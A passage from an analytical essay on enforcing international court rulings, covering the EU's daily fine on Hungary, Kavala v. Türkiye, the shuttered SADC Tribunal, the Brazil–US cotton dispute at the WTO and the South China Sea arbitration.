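That is about 116 euros for each of Hungary's roughly 9.5 million inhabitants. Reported totals agree with this calculation. Hungarian Conservative's *EU Commission's Migration Fines on Hungary Exceed €500M* says the fines had passed 500 million euros by mid-April 2025, and the calculation gives 507 million for 15 April. Rónay's figure for the end of August 2026 is one billion, and the calculation gives 1.01 billion.

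About 900 million euros of the total had accrued by the time Magyar's government took office in May 2026, and about 200 million has accrued since.

### A new government with the same border policy

Magyar had promised to deal with the fine quickly. But after it had grown by 69 million euros during his term, he called it "unfair and unacceptable" and the judgment over-politicised, Zsiros reports. He argued that almost every member state now wanted to stop illegal migration and that some were using similar measures by other means. He also asked the EU to return the money already paid.

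European policy has moved in his direction. Italy has opened an asylum centre in Albania, and stricter EU asylum rules, known as the migration pact, began to apply in June 2026. But the Court ordered Hungary to register asylum applications, and a state can do that while keeping a strict policy. If other governments are refusing to register applications, the Commission has reason to sue them too.

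On 4 September Magyar announced that the migration crisis regime, due to expire three days later, would continue until 31 December. He said the government needed time to negotiate new legislation that would satisfy EU law and keep strict border controls. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions for an emergency do not exist and that Hungary could change its laws through ordinary parliamentary procedure. If the fine runs throughout the extension, Hungary will owe about 115 million euros more.

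Hungary's difficulty is almost the opposite of that in Poland, where Donald Tusk's government wants to comply but cannot get its laws past the president. Magyar won by a landslide and could have ended the crisis regime in September by letting it expire. Rónay thinks he is afraid of what Fidesz, Orbán's party, would say if he looked soft on migration. Accepting more asylum seekers is still politically risky in Hungary, even after the change of government.

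The request for a refund may also have weakened the fine's effect, because a prime minister who expects to get the money back has less reason to comply quickly.

Even so, the fine seems to have had more effect on Magyar than on Orbán. Orbán could present it as proof that he was standing up to Brussels, but Magyar, whose government promised to repair relations with the EU, has to explain why Hungary is still losing a million euros a day. He has negotiated over the fine since his first weeks in office, though he is looking for the smallest change that will end it.

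### Letting two laws expire

Hungary's crisis regime and embassy procedure are temporary and expire at the end of 2026. Euronews' *Expiring emergency migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported in September that the two sides were exploring whether Hungary could end the fine simply by letting both measures lapse, without softening its border policy. Experts doubted that this would satisfy the Court.

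The 2024 judgment supports their doubts, since expiry would affect each of the three remaining breaches differently:

- **Access to asylum.** This would improve most. Without the embassy procedure or a declared crisis, the ordinary rules would apply again and people could apply inside Hungary.
- **Removals across the fence.** The police can use this power only during a declared crisis, so it would lapse in practice. But unless parliament repealed it, the government could revive it by declaring another crisis.
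- **The right to stay during an appeal.** The unclear provision is part of the ordinary asylum law and applies outside a crisis, so expiry would leave it exactly as it was.

Hungary had told the Court that in practice it did not expel people before a final decision. The judges replied that officials can change a practice whenever they like, so Hungary had to amend the law. A promise not to declare another crisis would be just as easy to reverse.

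Hungary might argue that the migration pact has replaced the old EU rules on which the judgment rests. Rónay thinks this could support a request to review the fine, but only once Hungary has repealed the national rules that led to it. The pact also creates new obligations, and Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* reported in June 2026 that Hungary had not put them into its law either. The Commission could bring a new infringement case over that, but the European Policy Centre's *Closing the compliance gap in migration and asylum after Hungary's elections* describes this as doubtful because many other states may not be ready to apply the pact.

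### The veto over the EU budget

The EU hopes to agree on its next seven-year budget by the end of 2026, and all 27 governments must approve it. Magyar has openly linked the budget to the fine. He told journalists he believed Hungary would get its money back, "since the budget requires a unanimous decision". In October he said the two sides should settle the fine before the budget deal, and that the others very much wanted that deal in December, according to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026).

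Hungary cannot stop the deductions with a veto, because the Commission makes them without a vote. The Commission also could not easily return the money, because it has no power to reduce a fine set by the Court. But the other governments could compensate Hungary through the new budget. If they gave it an extra 1.1 billion euros for roads and railways, the EU's books would still show the fine as paid, but Hungary would have lost almost nothing. The other 26 governments might see that as a cheap way to get agreement on a budget of more than a trillion euros.

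Orbán had shown that this kind of pressure can work. In December 2023 the Commission released 10 billion euros of frozen funds while he was threatening to block EU decisions on Ukraine. Barrett calls this effectively extortion and points out that the sum is far larger than the asylum fine. Hungary's veto lets it delay decisions that are worth far more to the other member states than the million euros a day the Commission can take from Hungary.

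Magyar cannot use the veto freely, however. Hungary receives more from the EU budget than it pays in, so a long delay would hurt it too. In May he also agreed with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on terms for releasing 16.4 billion euros of frozen EU money, which Hungary will receive only if it completes a series of reforms. The daily fine would take 45 years to reach that amount. Because Magyar needs the Commission's approval for those reforms, he has good reason to avoid a fight over one billion euros.

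On 2 December 2026 Márton Hajdu, a member of parliament for Magyar's party, Tisza, told Euronews that the talks were very intensive and that he expected an agreement sooner rather than later. Hungary's budget plan for 2027 already leaves out the fine. *Hungary nears deal with Brussels to end €1 million daily migration fine* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission gave no details of the talks and still insisted on full compliance with the Court's rulings. By 5 December neither side had announced a deal. If the Commission accepts that letting the two laws expire is enough to comply, the fine will stop at about 1.13 billion euros, but the power to remove people across the fence could remain in Hungarian law, and the next government that declares a crisis could use it.

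## Courts with no funds to withhold: Kavala v. Türkiye and the Southern African tribunal

The European Commission can collect unpaid fines by deducting them from money the EU owes its members. In most international organisations the members pay the organisation, so its court has nothing to deduct fines from. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is in this position. In December 2019 it told Türkiye to release Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights defender. It has ruled for him twice more, and in December 2026 he was still in prison.

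The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), which then had 15 member states, fared worse. In 2008 it ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the other governments then helped shut the tribunal down.

### What the Strasbourg court can order

The Strasbourg court belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states. People who have failed to get redress in their national courts can complain to the Strasbourg court that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court can award them compensation and occasionally orders a specific step, such as releasing a prisoner. The Committee of Ministers, made up of a representative of each member government, then supervises how the state carries out the judgment.

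Governments usually pay the compensation, which tends to be modest. If a government refuses to pay, the Committee can do little except ask again. In 2014 the Court ordered Türkiye to pay Cyprus 90 million euros for the families of people missing since the 1974 invasion and for Greek Cypriots living in the Turkish-held north. Ten years later Türkiye still had not paid.

In 2000 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed daily fines for states that persistently ignore judgments. When the governments revised the Convention in 2004, they chose a milder procedure, Article 46(4), which took effect in 2010. The unpaid Cyprus award suggests that daily fines might have achieved little, because the Council would have had no way to collect them.

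### The order to release Kavala

Turkish police detained Kavala on 18 October 2017. Prosecutors suspected him of trying to overthrow the government through the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park, and of involvement in the failed coup of July 2016. On 10 December 2019 the Strasbourg court found no reasonable grounds for these suspicions. It also found a violation of Article 18, which forbids states to restrict people's rights for a hidden purpose, because the real aim was to silence him. It told Türkiye to secure his immediate release.

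A Turkish court acquitted Kavala of the Gezi charges in February 2020. According to Kolbjørnsen (2026), in *European Court of Human Rights*, prosecutors then kept him in prison on espionage allegations drawn from the same investigation. The government argued that the 2019 judgment did not cover his detention on the new charge. Poland's Disciplinary Chamber also read the first interim order against it narrowly.

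The Committee of Ministers called for Kavala's release again and again from 2020, in decisions and formal resolutions. When that failed, it turned to Article 46(4), which works in three steps:

1. The Committee concludes that a state is refusing to carry out a final judgment, and gives it formal notice.
2. If two thirds of the member states' representatives agree, the Committee asks the Court whether the state has failed in its duty to comply.
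3. If the Court says yes, it returns the case to the Committee, which considers what measures to take.

This procedure resembles the EU's second infringement case under Article 260(2) TFEU, but without the fine. The Convention does not specify what measures the Committee can take at the end of it.

The Committee referred Kavala's case to the Court on 2 February 2022. On 25 April, while the judges were still considering it, an Istanbul court convicted him over the Gezi protests and gave him an aggravated life sentence, which allows no parole. On 11 July the Strasbourg court held by 16 votes to 1 that Türkiye had failed to comply with the 2019 judgment. It found that the facts behind the espionage charge were essentially the ones it had already rejected. If the court looked only at the name of a charge, a state could defeat any release order by renaming the same accusation.

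### Why Azerbaijan released Ilgar Mammadov

The Committee had used Article 46(4) only once before, against Azerbaijan. Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician who planned to run for president, had visited a town after riots there and blogged about what he saw. The authorities arrested him and accused him of stirring up the unrest. The Strasbourg court reached much the same conclusions as it later did about Kavala, including that the authorities' real aim was to silence or punish a critic.

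| | Mammadov | Kavala |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | February 2013 | October 2017 |
| First Strasbourg judgment | May 2014 | December 2019 |
| Referral under Article 46(4) | December 2017 | February 2022 |
| Judgment on non-compliance | May 2019 | July 2022 |
| Release | August 2018 | still in prison in December 2026 |
| National courts' response to the conviction | quashed it in April 2020 | refused a retrial in October 2026 |

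An Azerbaijani court released Mammadov eight months after the referral, before the Strasbourg court had ruled. The release was conditional and left his conviction in place. The Strasbourg court still ruled against Azerbaijan, because it judged the state's conduct as of the date of the referral. Azerbaijan's Supreme Court then quashed the conviction, and the Committee closed the case in September 2020.

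The timing suggests that the procedure helped, but Azerbaijan also had little to lose by releasing Mammadov. He had served five and a half years of a seven-year sentence, and President Ilham Aliyev had won re-election four months earlier. In Türkiye, by contrast, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had publicly accused Kavala of financing the Gezi protests. Freeing Kavala would cast doubt on the government's claim that the protests were an organised plot, and on the case against his co-defendants.

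Azerbaijan kept jailing critics after Mammadov's release. In April 2024 the authorities arrested Anar Mammadli, an election monitor whose earlier imprisonment the Strasbourg court had also found to be politically motivated.

### The third judgment and the Turkish courts' answer

Kavala brought a new complaint in January 2024 about his conviction and his detention since the first judgment. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) ruled for him on 25 August 2026 by 15 votes to 2. It found that the Turkish courts had treated public debate, work with civil society groups and support for peaceful protest as an extremely serious crime, without showing that he had taken part in any violence. It also found that the trial had been unfair and that a life sentence with no prospect of review was inhuman. The Court required Türkiye to release Kavala at the earliest possible date and to treat his conviction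 as "null and void" under the Convention. It described a wider problem in which the executive could influence judges in politically sensitive cases.

Those words could free Kavala only if a Turkish authority acted on them. In September the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers called the case unique and asked Türkiye to explain by 14 October how it would release him (*H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)*, 2026). On 13 October the Istanbul court that had convicted him refused to release or retry him. It held that he should have used all his remedies in Türkiye before going to Strasbourg, and that accepting anything else would let an international court exceed its powers and interfere with a sovereign state's justice system (Agos, *AİHM'in Kavala kararına üst mahkemeden red kararı*, 2026).

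A second Istanbul court rejected Kavala's appeal on 13 November because he still had a case before Turkey's Constitutional Court. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) points out that the Strasbourg judges had already rejected this objection. They had excused him from waiting for that court's ruling partly because it was taking far too long.

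Turkish courts are sometimes willing to reopen cases after Strasbourg judgments. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) gives government figures on retrial requests from people convicted over alleged links to the Gülen movement, which Erdoğan blames for the coup attempt. Turkish courts granted 1,499 of the 1,598 requests, about 94 percent. By October 2026 only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal, and the rest were still pending. The Strasbourg judgments behind these requests date from 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the retrials will correct the convictions or only delay a final decision.

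A political settlement may free other prisoners whom the court's judgments have not. In *H46-42 Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey (Application No. 14305/17)* (2026), the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers again urges Türkiye to release the politicians Selahattin Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ Şenoğlu. The Committee suggests using a new Turkish law that will allow the authorities to postpone some sentences once the Kurdish militant group PKK has disarmed and disbanded. That law would be of little help to Kavala, whose conviction is unrelated to the PKK.

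The Turkish government has long told the Committee that its courts are independent, so it cannot order them to free anyone. Poland made much the same argument over the Disciplinary Chamber. But the Turkish justice ministry can ask the country's highest criminal court to overturn a final decision, and Kavala's lawyers have now asked it to, according to Bianet's *Osman Kavala’nın avukatlarından HSK'ya suç duyurusu, Bakanlığa başvuru* (2026). They have also filed a complaint against the judges who refused to carry out the August judgment.

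### Whether to suspend or expel Türkiye

The Committee has already made public demands, passed resolutions and used Article 46(4). Its main remaining sanction is in Article 8 of the Council of Europe's statute. If a member seriously violates human rights or the rule of law, the Committee can suspend its right to be represented in the organisation, ask it to withdraw, and expel it if it refuses.

It has rarely gone that far. Greece's military government withdrew in 1969 when it was about to be suspended, and the country returned in 1974 after the regime fell. In 2022 the Committee suspended Russia the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and expelled it three weeks later.

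Supporters of tougher action against Türkiye can argue that if a government keeps all its rights after three judgments, other members may conclude that they can ignore the Court too. Türkiye also sits on the Committee that supervises judgments, including those against itself. Sergiy Vlasenko, who follows the implementation of judgments for the Parliamentary Assembly, called the August ruling "a wake-up call", according to the assembly. In October 2023 the assembly had threatened to contest the Turkish delegation's credentials if Kavala was still in prison the following January. The delegation kept its seats even though he was still in prison then.

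The strongest reason against expulsion is that it would mainly hurt the people the Court protects. A state that leaves the Council of Europe also leaves the Convention, so about 85 million people in Türkiye would lose the right to complain to Strasbourg about later violations. At the end of 2024, complaints against Türkiye made up about a third of the Court's pending cases. The Convention would also no longer bar the government from bringing back the death penalty, as Erdoğan has repeatedly talked of doing. The official commentary on Article 46(4) similarly says that a state which defies the Court needs the Council's discipline more than others. The other governments also want Türkiye's cooperation on defence and migration, which may weigh more with them than they admit.

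Most of these objections do not apply to suspension. A suspended state loses its seats and votes, but the Convention still binds it and its people can still complain to the Court. The Committee could suspend Türkiye and restore its rights as soon as Kavala is released.

Suspension is a weak sanction, however, and the member can retaliate. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the Council of Europe ran short of money. In 2019 the assembly let the delegation back with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea. Russia had put pressure on the organisation by withholding money, as the EU can do to its members.

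Suspending Türkiye would still be worth trying, although it would probably not free Kavala by itself. The Committee's demands have not freed him in more than six years, and suspension would leave his right to complain intact. Threatening expulsion makes less sense, because Turkish ministers know how much the other members would lose if they carried it out.

### Zimbabwe's farms before the SADC Tribunal

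From 2000, Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe seized thousands of white-owned farms. It said it was correcting the injustice of colonial rule, which had given a small white minority much of the best land. In 2005 it amended the constitution so that owners could no longer challenge a seizure in court, and it refused to pay for the land itself.

Mike Campbell, a white farmer, took his case to the SADC Tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in October 2007, and 77 others later joined. That December the tribunal issued an interim order requiring Zimbabwe to let Campbell stay on his farm while the case continued. In June 2008 a gang abducted and beat Campbell, his wife and his son-in-law.

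The tribunal ruled for the farmers on 28 November 2008. It held unanimously that Zimbabwe had denied them access to a court and owed them fair compensation. By four votes to one, it also found racial discrimination, because the seizures affected only white farmers. The judges said they might have decided the discrimination point differently if the government had given the land to poor and landless people rather than to people with political connections.

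Mugabe dismissed the ruling as nonsense, and the seizures continued. In January 2010 Zimbabwe's High Court accepted that the tribunal had jurisdiction but refused to enforce its decision, saying enforcement would conflict with the country's constitution and land policy.

The tribunal could not impose a sanction itself. Under its rules, it had to report a disobedient state to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which could then take "appropriate action". It reported Zimbabwe several times, including in June 2009 and July 2010. But the Summit normally decides by consensus, so Zimbabwe had a say in whether it was punished, and the Summit never imposed a sanction.

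### How the heads of state closed the tribunal

In August 2010 the Summit suspended the tribunal's work and ordered a review. The consultant who carried it out concluded that SADC had lawfully established the tribunal and that its decisions were binding. Campbell died in April 2011 without getting his farm back. In May, despite these findings, the heads of state extended the suspension, barred the tribunal from hearing even pending cases, and did not replace or reappoint judges whose terms had ended.

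In 2014 the leaders signed a new protocol that would limit the tribunal to disputes between states. A farmer like Campbell would need another government to sue for him, and governments seldom sue each other; the EU has had only a handful of such cases. Ten years later, even this protocol had too few ratifications to take effect.

Zimbabwe argued that the tribunal had never had authority over it, initially on the grounds that too few states had ratified the tribunal's original protocol. This was a poor argument, because the members had amended the SADC treaty in 2001 to make the protocol part of the treaty. Zimbabwe had also nominated a judge and defended the Campbell case before raising the objection.

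The governments complained that they had created the tribunal to help with economic integration and had not agreed to a human rights court. The SADC treaty names human rights, democracy and the rule of law among its principles, but it contains no list of rights. The tribunal inferred from those principles that it could judge how Zimbabwe treated its farmers. The EU's Court of Justice did something similar in 2018, when it read a general treaty provision as requiring member states to keep their courts independent.

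The tribunal's reading was ambitious, but it had support in the text. The original protocol expressly let individuals sue a state after trying its national courts, which is hard to reconcile with a tribunal meant only for trade policy. If the governments thought the tribunal had gone too far, they could have amended the treaty to define its powers more narrowly. Instead they stopped all its work, including cases between SADC and its employees, which had nothing to do with human rights or land.

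### What South African courts could still do

Some of the farmers enforced part of their victory through South Africa's courts. In 2013 the Constitutional Court allowed them to enforce an order that Zimbabwe pay their legal costs, and in 2015 a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government went to auction. The sale did not return the farms, but it shows that a court without a budget can sometimes collect money through the national courts of another member. This works only where the defiant state owns property there that is not protected by immunity, as an embassy is.

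In December 2018, in a case brought by the Law Society of South Africa, the same court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully and irrationally when he joined the decision to suspend the tribunal and signed the 2014 protocol. South Africa had ratified the SADC treaty, and the president could not help other leaders strip people of the treaty's protection without following its amendment procedure. The judges ordered Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, to withdraw the signature, and South Africa did so in 2019. But they had no power over the other heads of state, and the tribunal stayed closed.

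### Ignoring a court and disabling it

Türkiye has kept Kavala, Demirtaş and Yüksekdağ Şenoğlu in prison despite the Court's judgments, but it has not stopped the Court from working. Other people can still bring cases, most governments still carry out most judgments, and a future Turkish government could free all three under the existing rulings. In southern Africa, one government's defiance ended with everyone in the region losing access to the tribunal, including people whose governments had obeyed it.

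The outcomes differed because of how the other member states responded. In Strasbourg they have repeatedly voted against Türkiye, though they have not suspended it. In SADC they had reasons to side with Zimbabwe. Several had fought colonial or white-minority rule alongside Mugabe. The tribunal also reported disobedience to the members' heads of state, and backing it would have strengthened a court that could later rule against any of them.

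The Strasbourg court has also faced joint pressure from governments. In May 2025 the leaders of nine member states, including Italy, Denmark and Poland, published a letter complaining that the Court had interpreted the Convention too broadly in migration cases. They asked for more freedom to expel foreign criminals but did not propose closing the Court. Its judges serve single nine-year terms and stay in office until their successors arrive, so governments cannot leave the Court without judges by failing to make appointments, as SADC's leaders did with their tribunal.

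Where new judges need every member's consent, a single government can do the same damage. The United States has done so at the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

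## Trade retaliation and arbitration: the US cotton case and the South China Sea

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can let a state that wins a case raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser does not comply, but it has no funding to withhold from its members. Brazil threatened the United States with such tariffs over cotton subsidies. After 12 years, Brazil had obtained about 800 million dollars and a change in American law that Congress later mostly reversed. The Philippines won an arbitration against China over the South China Sea in 2016, but the law of the sea gave it no comparable sanction. China took no part in the case and still rejects the result.

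### How a WTO case leads to retaliation

A government that believes another has broken trade rules must first ask it for talks. If the talks fail, it can request a panel, usually of three trade experts. The defendant can block the first request but not the second, because the panel then goes ahead unless every WTO member opposes it, including the state that asked. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal court. The ruling becomes binding once the members adopt it, which they do unless they all agree not to. Before 1995 the loser could block a ruling on its own.

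The losing state gets a reasonable period to change its law. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done enough, a compliance panel decides, and either side can appeal again. The winner can then ask to retaliate, usually by raising its tariffs above the limits it has promised. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it.

WTO arbitrators normally base the amount of retaliation on the harm to the winning country. If an illegal American subsidy costs Brazil 100 million dollars in exports each year, Brazil may block about the same value of American goods. The EU's Court of Justice sets daily fines to make a government comply, but WTO retaliation may be worth far less than what the losing government gains by continuing the violation.

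### Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies

In the 2000s the United States gave its cotton industry about 3.55 billion dollars a year in support, for a crop worth about 4.26 billion. Brazil complained that the subsidies lowered the world price and reduced Brazilian growers' sales. *Status of the WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case* (Schnepf 2014), written for the US Congress, gives most of the history.

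| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Brazil starts the case |
| September 2004 | The panel rules for Brazil |
| March 2005 | The Appellate Body upholds the main findings |
| December 2007 | A compliance panel finds the American changes inadequate |
| June 2008 | The Appellate Body upholds that ruling |
| August 2009 | Arbitrators set the amount of retaliation |
| April 2010 | The United States agrees to pay Brazil to hold off |
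| October 2014 | The two governments settle |

Brazil thus waited seven years to learn how far it could retaliate. Meanwhile, the United States had been paying exporters and textile mills to buy American cotton under one illegal programme, which it ended 13 months after the WTO's deadline. Brazil wanted to impose 350 million dollars' worth of retaliation for those months. The arbitrators refused, because a state may retaliate only while a breach continues. Trade lawyers call this the "three-year free pass", since a government can break the rules until it loses in court and owe nothing if it then stops. In the EU, by contrast, Poland still had to pay its past fines over the Turów mine after settling the dispute.

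Brazil asked for three billion dollars in retaliation. The arbitrators estimated that the world price of cotton would have been 9.38 cents a pound higher without the US subsidies that rose when prices fell, and that growers outside the United States were losing about 2.9 billion dollars a year. Brazil produced 5.1 percent of the cotton grown outside the United States, so they allowed it 147.3 million dollars a year. They allowed a second amount for cheap government guarantees on loans to foreign buyers of American farm goods, which varied with how much exporters used the guarantees. Based on 2008 data, this second amount was 682 million dollars, which gave Brazil a total of 829.3 million for 2010.

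The arbitrators also refused to increase the permitted retaliation to press the United States to comply. About 95 percent of the harm from the price-linked subsidies would therefore bring no retaliation unless other countries also sued. Growers in Mali and Benin lost money too, but their countries imported too few American goods for a tariff to matter to the US government.

Some economists defend this limit. They think a government should be able to break a trade promise that has become too burdensome at home if it accepts retaliation in return, because governments would promise less if they had no way out. But this argument holds only if the retaliation makes up for the damage, and in the cotton case most of the countries that were harmed received nothing.

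### The cost of retaliating

A tariff on American goods also makes Brazilians pay more. Brazil imported $18.7 billion of goods from the United States, but most were machines, parts and materials that its own factories needed. The arbitrators accepted that taxing these would hurt Brazil too much. They also left out goods such as books and car parts, and consumer goods for which Brazil relied heavily on American suppliers. That left $409.7 million of goods in 2007 that Brazil could reasonably tax. This threshold would rise and fall with Brazil's imports from the United States.

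Brazil could use any retaliation rights above the threshold in other fields, which trade lawyers call cross-retaliation. For 2010 the threshold was 561 million dollars. To use up that amount, Brazil drew up a preliminary list of 222 American products, with duties of up to 100 percent, according to Schnepf (2010), in *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*. It could use the remaining 268.3 million against American services and intellectual property, for example by letting Brazilian firms copy a patented American medicine without paying the patent holder.

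Suspending patents avoids much of the damage that tariffs do to the country that imposes them. Brazilian patients would have paid less for medicine, and American drug, software and film companies would have borne the loss. These companies weren't involved in the cotton trade, but they had considerable influence in Washington, and the threat gave them a new reason to want the dispute settled.

The two governments announced the outline of a deal on 6 April 2010, the day Brazil had planned to start retaliating. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but Brazil also had reason to settle, because its manufacturers feared losing access to American supplies. Baffes (2010), in *Learning from the "Cotton Problem"*, credits the deal with preventing a trade war but thinks it exposed the limits of the WTO's system.

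The effect of trade retaliation depends heavily on the size of the economy threatening it. In 2003 the EU threatened tariffs on about 2.2 billion dollars' worth of American goods over illegal American steel duties, and chose products from states that President George W. Bush needed for re-election. Bush lifted the duties before the tariffs began. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling. In 2007 arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to 21 million dollars a year. Ten years later it had not done so, and the United States had neither lifted the restrictions nor settled.

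### What Brazil got for its victory

Under the 2010 deal, the United States paid 147.3 million dollars a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton growers, the amount the arbitrators had set for the price-linked subsidies. It paid so that it could keep its own cotton programmes until Congress passed a new farm law. Some members of the House of Representatives tried to stop the payments in 2011 and failed.

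The US government cut the payment in September 2013 and stopped paying in October, after paying a total of nearly 496 million dollars. The agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said the government had lost the legal authority to continue. By then Brazil's threat to retaliate had also weakened. Its retaliation rights had fallen from an estimated one billion dollars on 2009 data to about 500 million on 2011 data, partly because the United States had tightened its loan guarantees. American exports to Brazil had also grown fast, which raised the threshold for retaliating against intellectual property so far that Brazil could no longer do so.

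The farm law of February 2014 excluded cotton from the main support that other crops received and offered growers subsidised insurance instead. Schnepf thinks Congress would probably not have treated cotton this way without the WTO ruling. But high cotton prices had already reduced what the old programmes paid, so growers gave up less than it seemed.

The two governments settled that October. Brazil dropped the case and gave up its right to retaliate in return for a final payment of 300 million dollars, according to USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014), an announcement by the US trade representative's office. That brought total payments to about 796 million dollars, less than the retaliation Brazil could have imposed in 2010 alone. The agreement, USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014), leaves open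 whether the United States had ever carried out the rulings. Brazil also promised in the agreement not to challenge the existing American cotton programmes until 30 September 2018.

Congress restored the main support for cotton in February 2018, before that promise had expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2022) puts average annual spending on the main programmes for cotton growers at 292 million dollars from 2015 to 2019 and 1.27 billion in 2020 and 2021. Payments vary with prices, so not every yearly change is due to the law. No country had challenged the restored support at the WTO by August 2022. Growers can receive payments when the price falls below a set level, which Congress raised from 36.7 to 42 cents a pound in 2025, according to UGA Extension (2025), the University of Georgia's farm advisory service.

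Brazil did better than most states that win a case against a powerful one, because it was paid and the subsidies shrank for several years. But a new Congress could undo the reform by passing a law, and Brazil would then have to start again by requesting talks.

### Appealing to a court with no judges

Brazil could hardly repeat even that success today. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and two of the last three members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal.

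But governments kept the right to appeal, and the WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A state that loses before a panel can therefore file an appeal that no one will hear, so the ruling never becomes binding and the winner doesn't get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia filed one in December 2022, after the EU won a ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same a month later over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

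The United States was complaining about the Appellate Body well before Donald Trump's first presidency. Administrations of both parties said it missed its 90-day deadline, treated its past rulings as binding precedent, and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Their main complaint was that it invented obligations governments had never accepted, especially in cases about duties on goods sold below their normal value. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of a November meeting, reports that the United States has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

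Poland made a similar objection to the EU's Court of Justice, but WTO members can correct an interpretation more easily than EU governments can, because they need only a three-quarters majority. The United States never won such a vote, and most other members wanted to keep the WTO's court. The United States disabled it alone, whereas SADC's heads of state had acted together to disable their tribunal.

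At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, the group's 102nd attempt. The United States refused again, saying that the body should not resume work while members were still discussing reform. Members have discussed making panel rulings final, which would prevent appeals to a body that cannot hear them but also give up on a court of appeal. A recent two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

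### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, based on a WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration. Participants promise in advance not to appeal to the empty court. If one of them loses to another before a panel, it can take the case to three arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Their award is binding, and the winner can still seek permission to retaliate.

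Cambodia became the 62nd member in September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that the participants account for 60.4 percent of world trade. The arrangement shows that willing governments can replace a court without the consent of the government that disabled it. But it cannot bind a state that stays out, as the United States has.

In November 2026, Brazil asked for a WTO panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, which only delays the panel until Brazil asks again. If Brazil wins, though, the United States can block the ruling by appealing "into the void", to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear cases. It could not do this in 2005. Brazil and the EU have both passed laws that let them retaliate anyway when an opponent blocks a ruling this way. A small economy could pass the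 same law but would gain little from it.

### A case without the defendant

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, within a boundary on its maps known as the nine-dash line. Much of that area lies within 200 nautical miles of the Philippines, where the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the Philippines the rights to fish and minerals. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. The Philippines started an arbitration in January 2013.

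China returned the documents and refused to take part. The case went ahead anyway, because states that join the convention agree in advance to compulsory arbitration of most disputes. Each side may normally choose one of the five arbitrators. China did not choose one, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, appointed that arbitrator as well as the three neutral members.

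Under the convention, if one side stays away, the arbitrators must still satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law, so the Philippines did not win automatically. The arbitrators treated a position paper that China had published in December 2014 as its objection to their jurisdiction, and held a separate hearing on it. They hired their own experts on coral reefs and navigation, searched for old surveys of the reefs, and questioned the Philippines about weak points in its evidence. They also sent China every document and invited it to comment.

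China raised a serious objection, arguing that the Philippine case was really about who owned land and where sea boundaries lay. The convention does not cover disputes over land ownership, and in 2006 China had used its right to opt out of arbitration on sea boundaries. The arbitrators replied that they could decide what rights a reef creates without deciding who owns it. Under the convention, a full island creates a zone of up to 200 nautical miles, but a rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own creates one of at most 12. A reef that is underwater at high tide creates no zone.

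The distinction mattered most for Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratly group, which Taiwan occupies. If it were a full island, its zone would overlap with that of the Philippines, and the arbitrators could not have ruled on the overlap without drawing a boundary. They found that it was legally a rock, even though it has fresh water and inhabitants, because the inhabitants depend on outside supplies. This strict reading would also undermine American and Japanese claims around some remote islets. By staying away, China gave up the chance to argue against this reading at the hearing and to choose an arbitrator who might have been more sympathetic.

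On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. They found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line beyond what the convention allowed. It had built an artificial island on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippine zone, without permission, and had severely harmed coral reefs. It had also illegally kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, though the arbitrators did not decide who owned the shoal.

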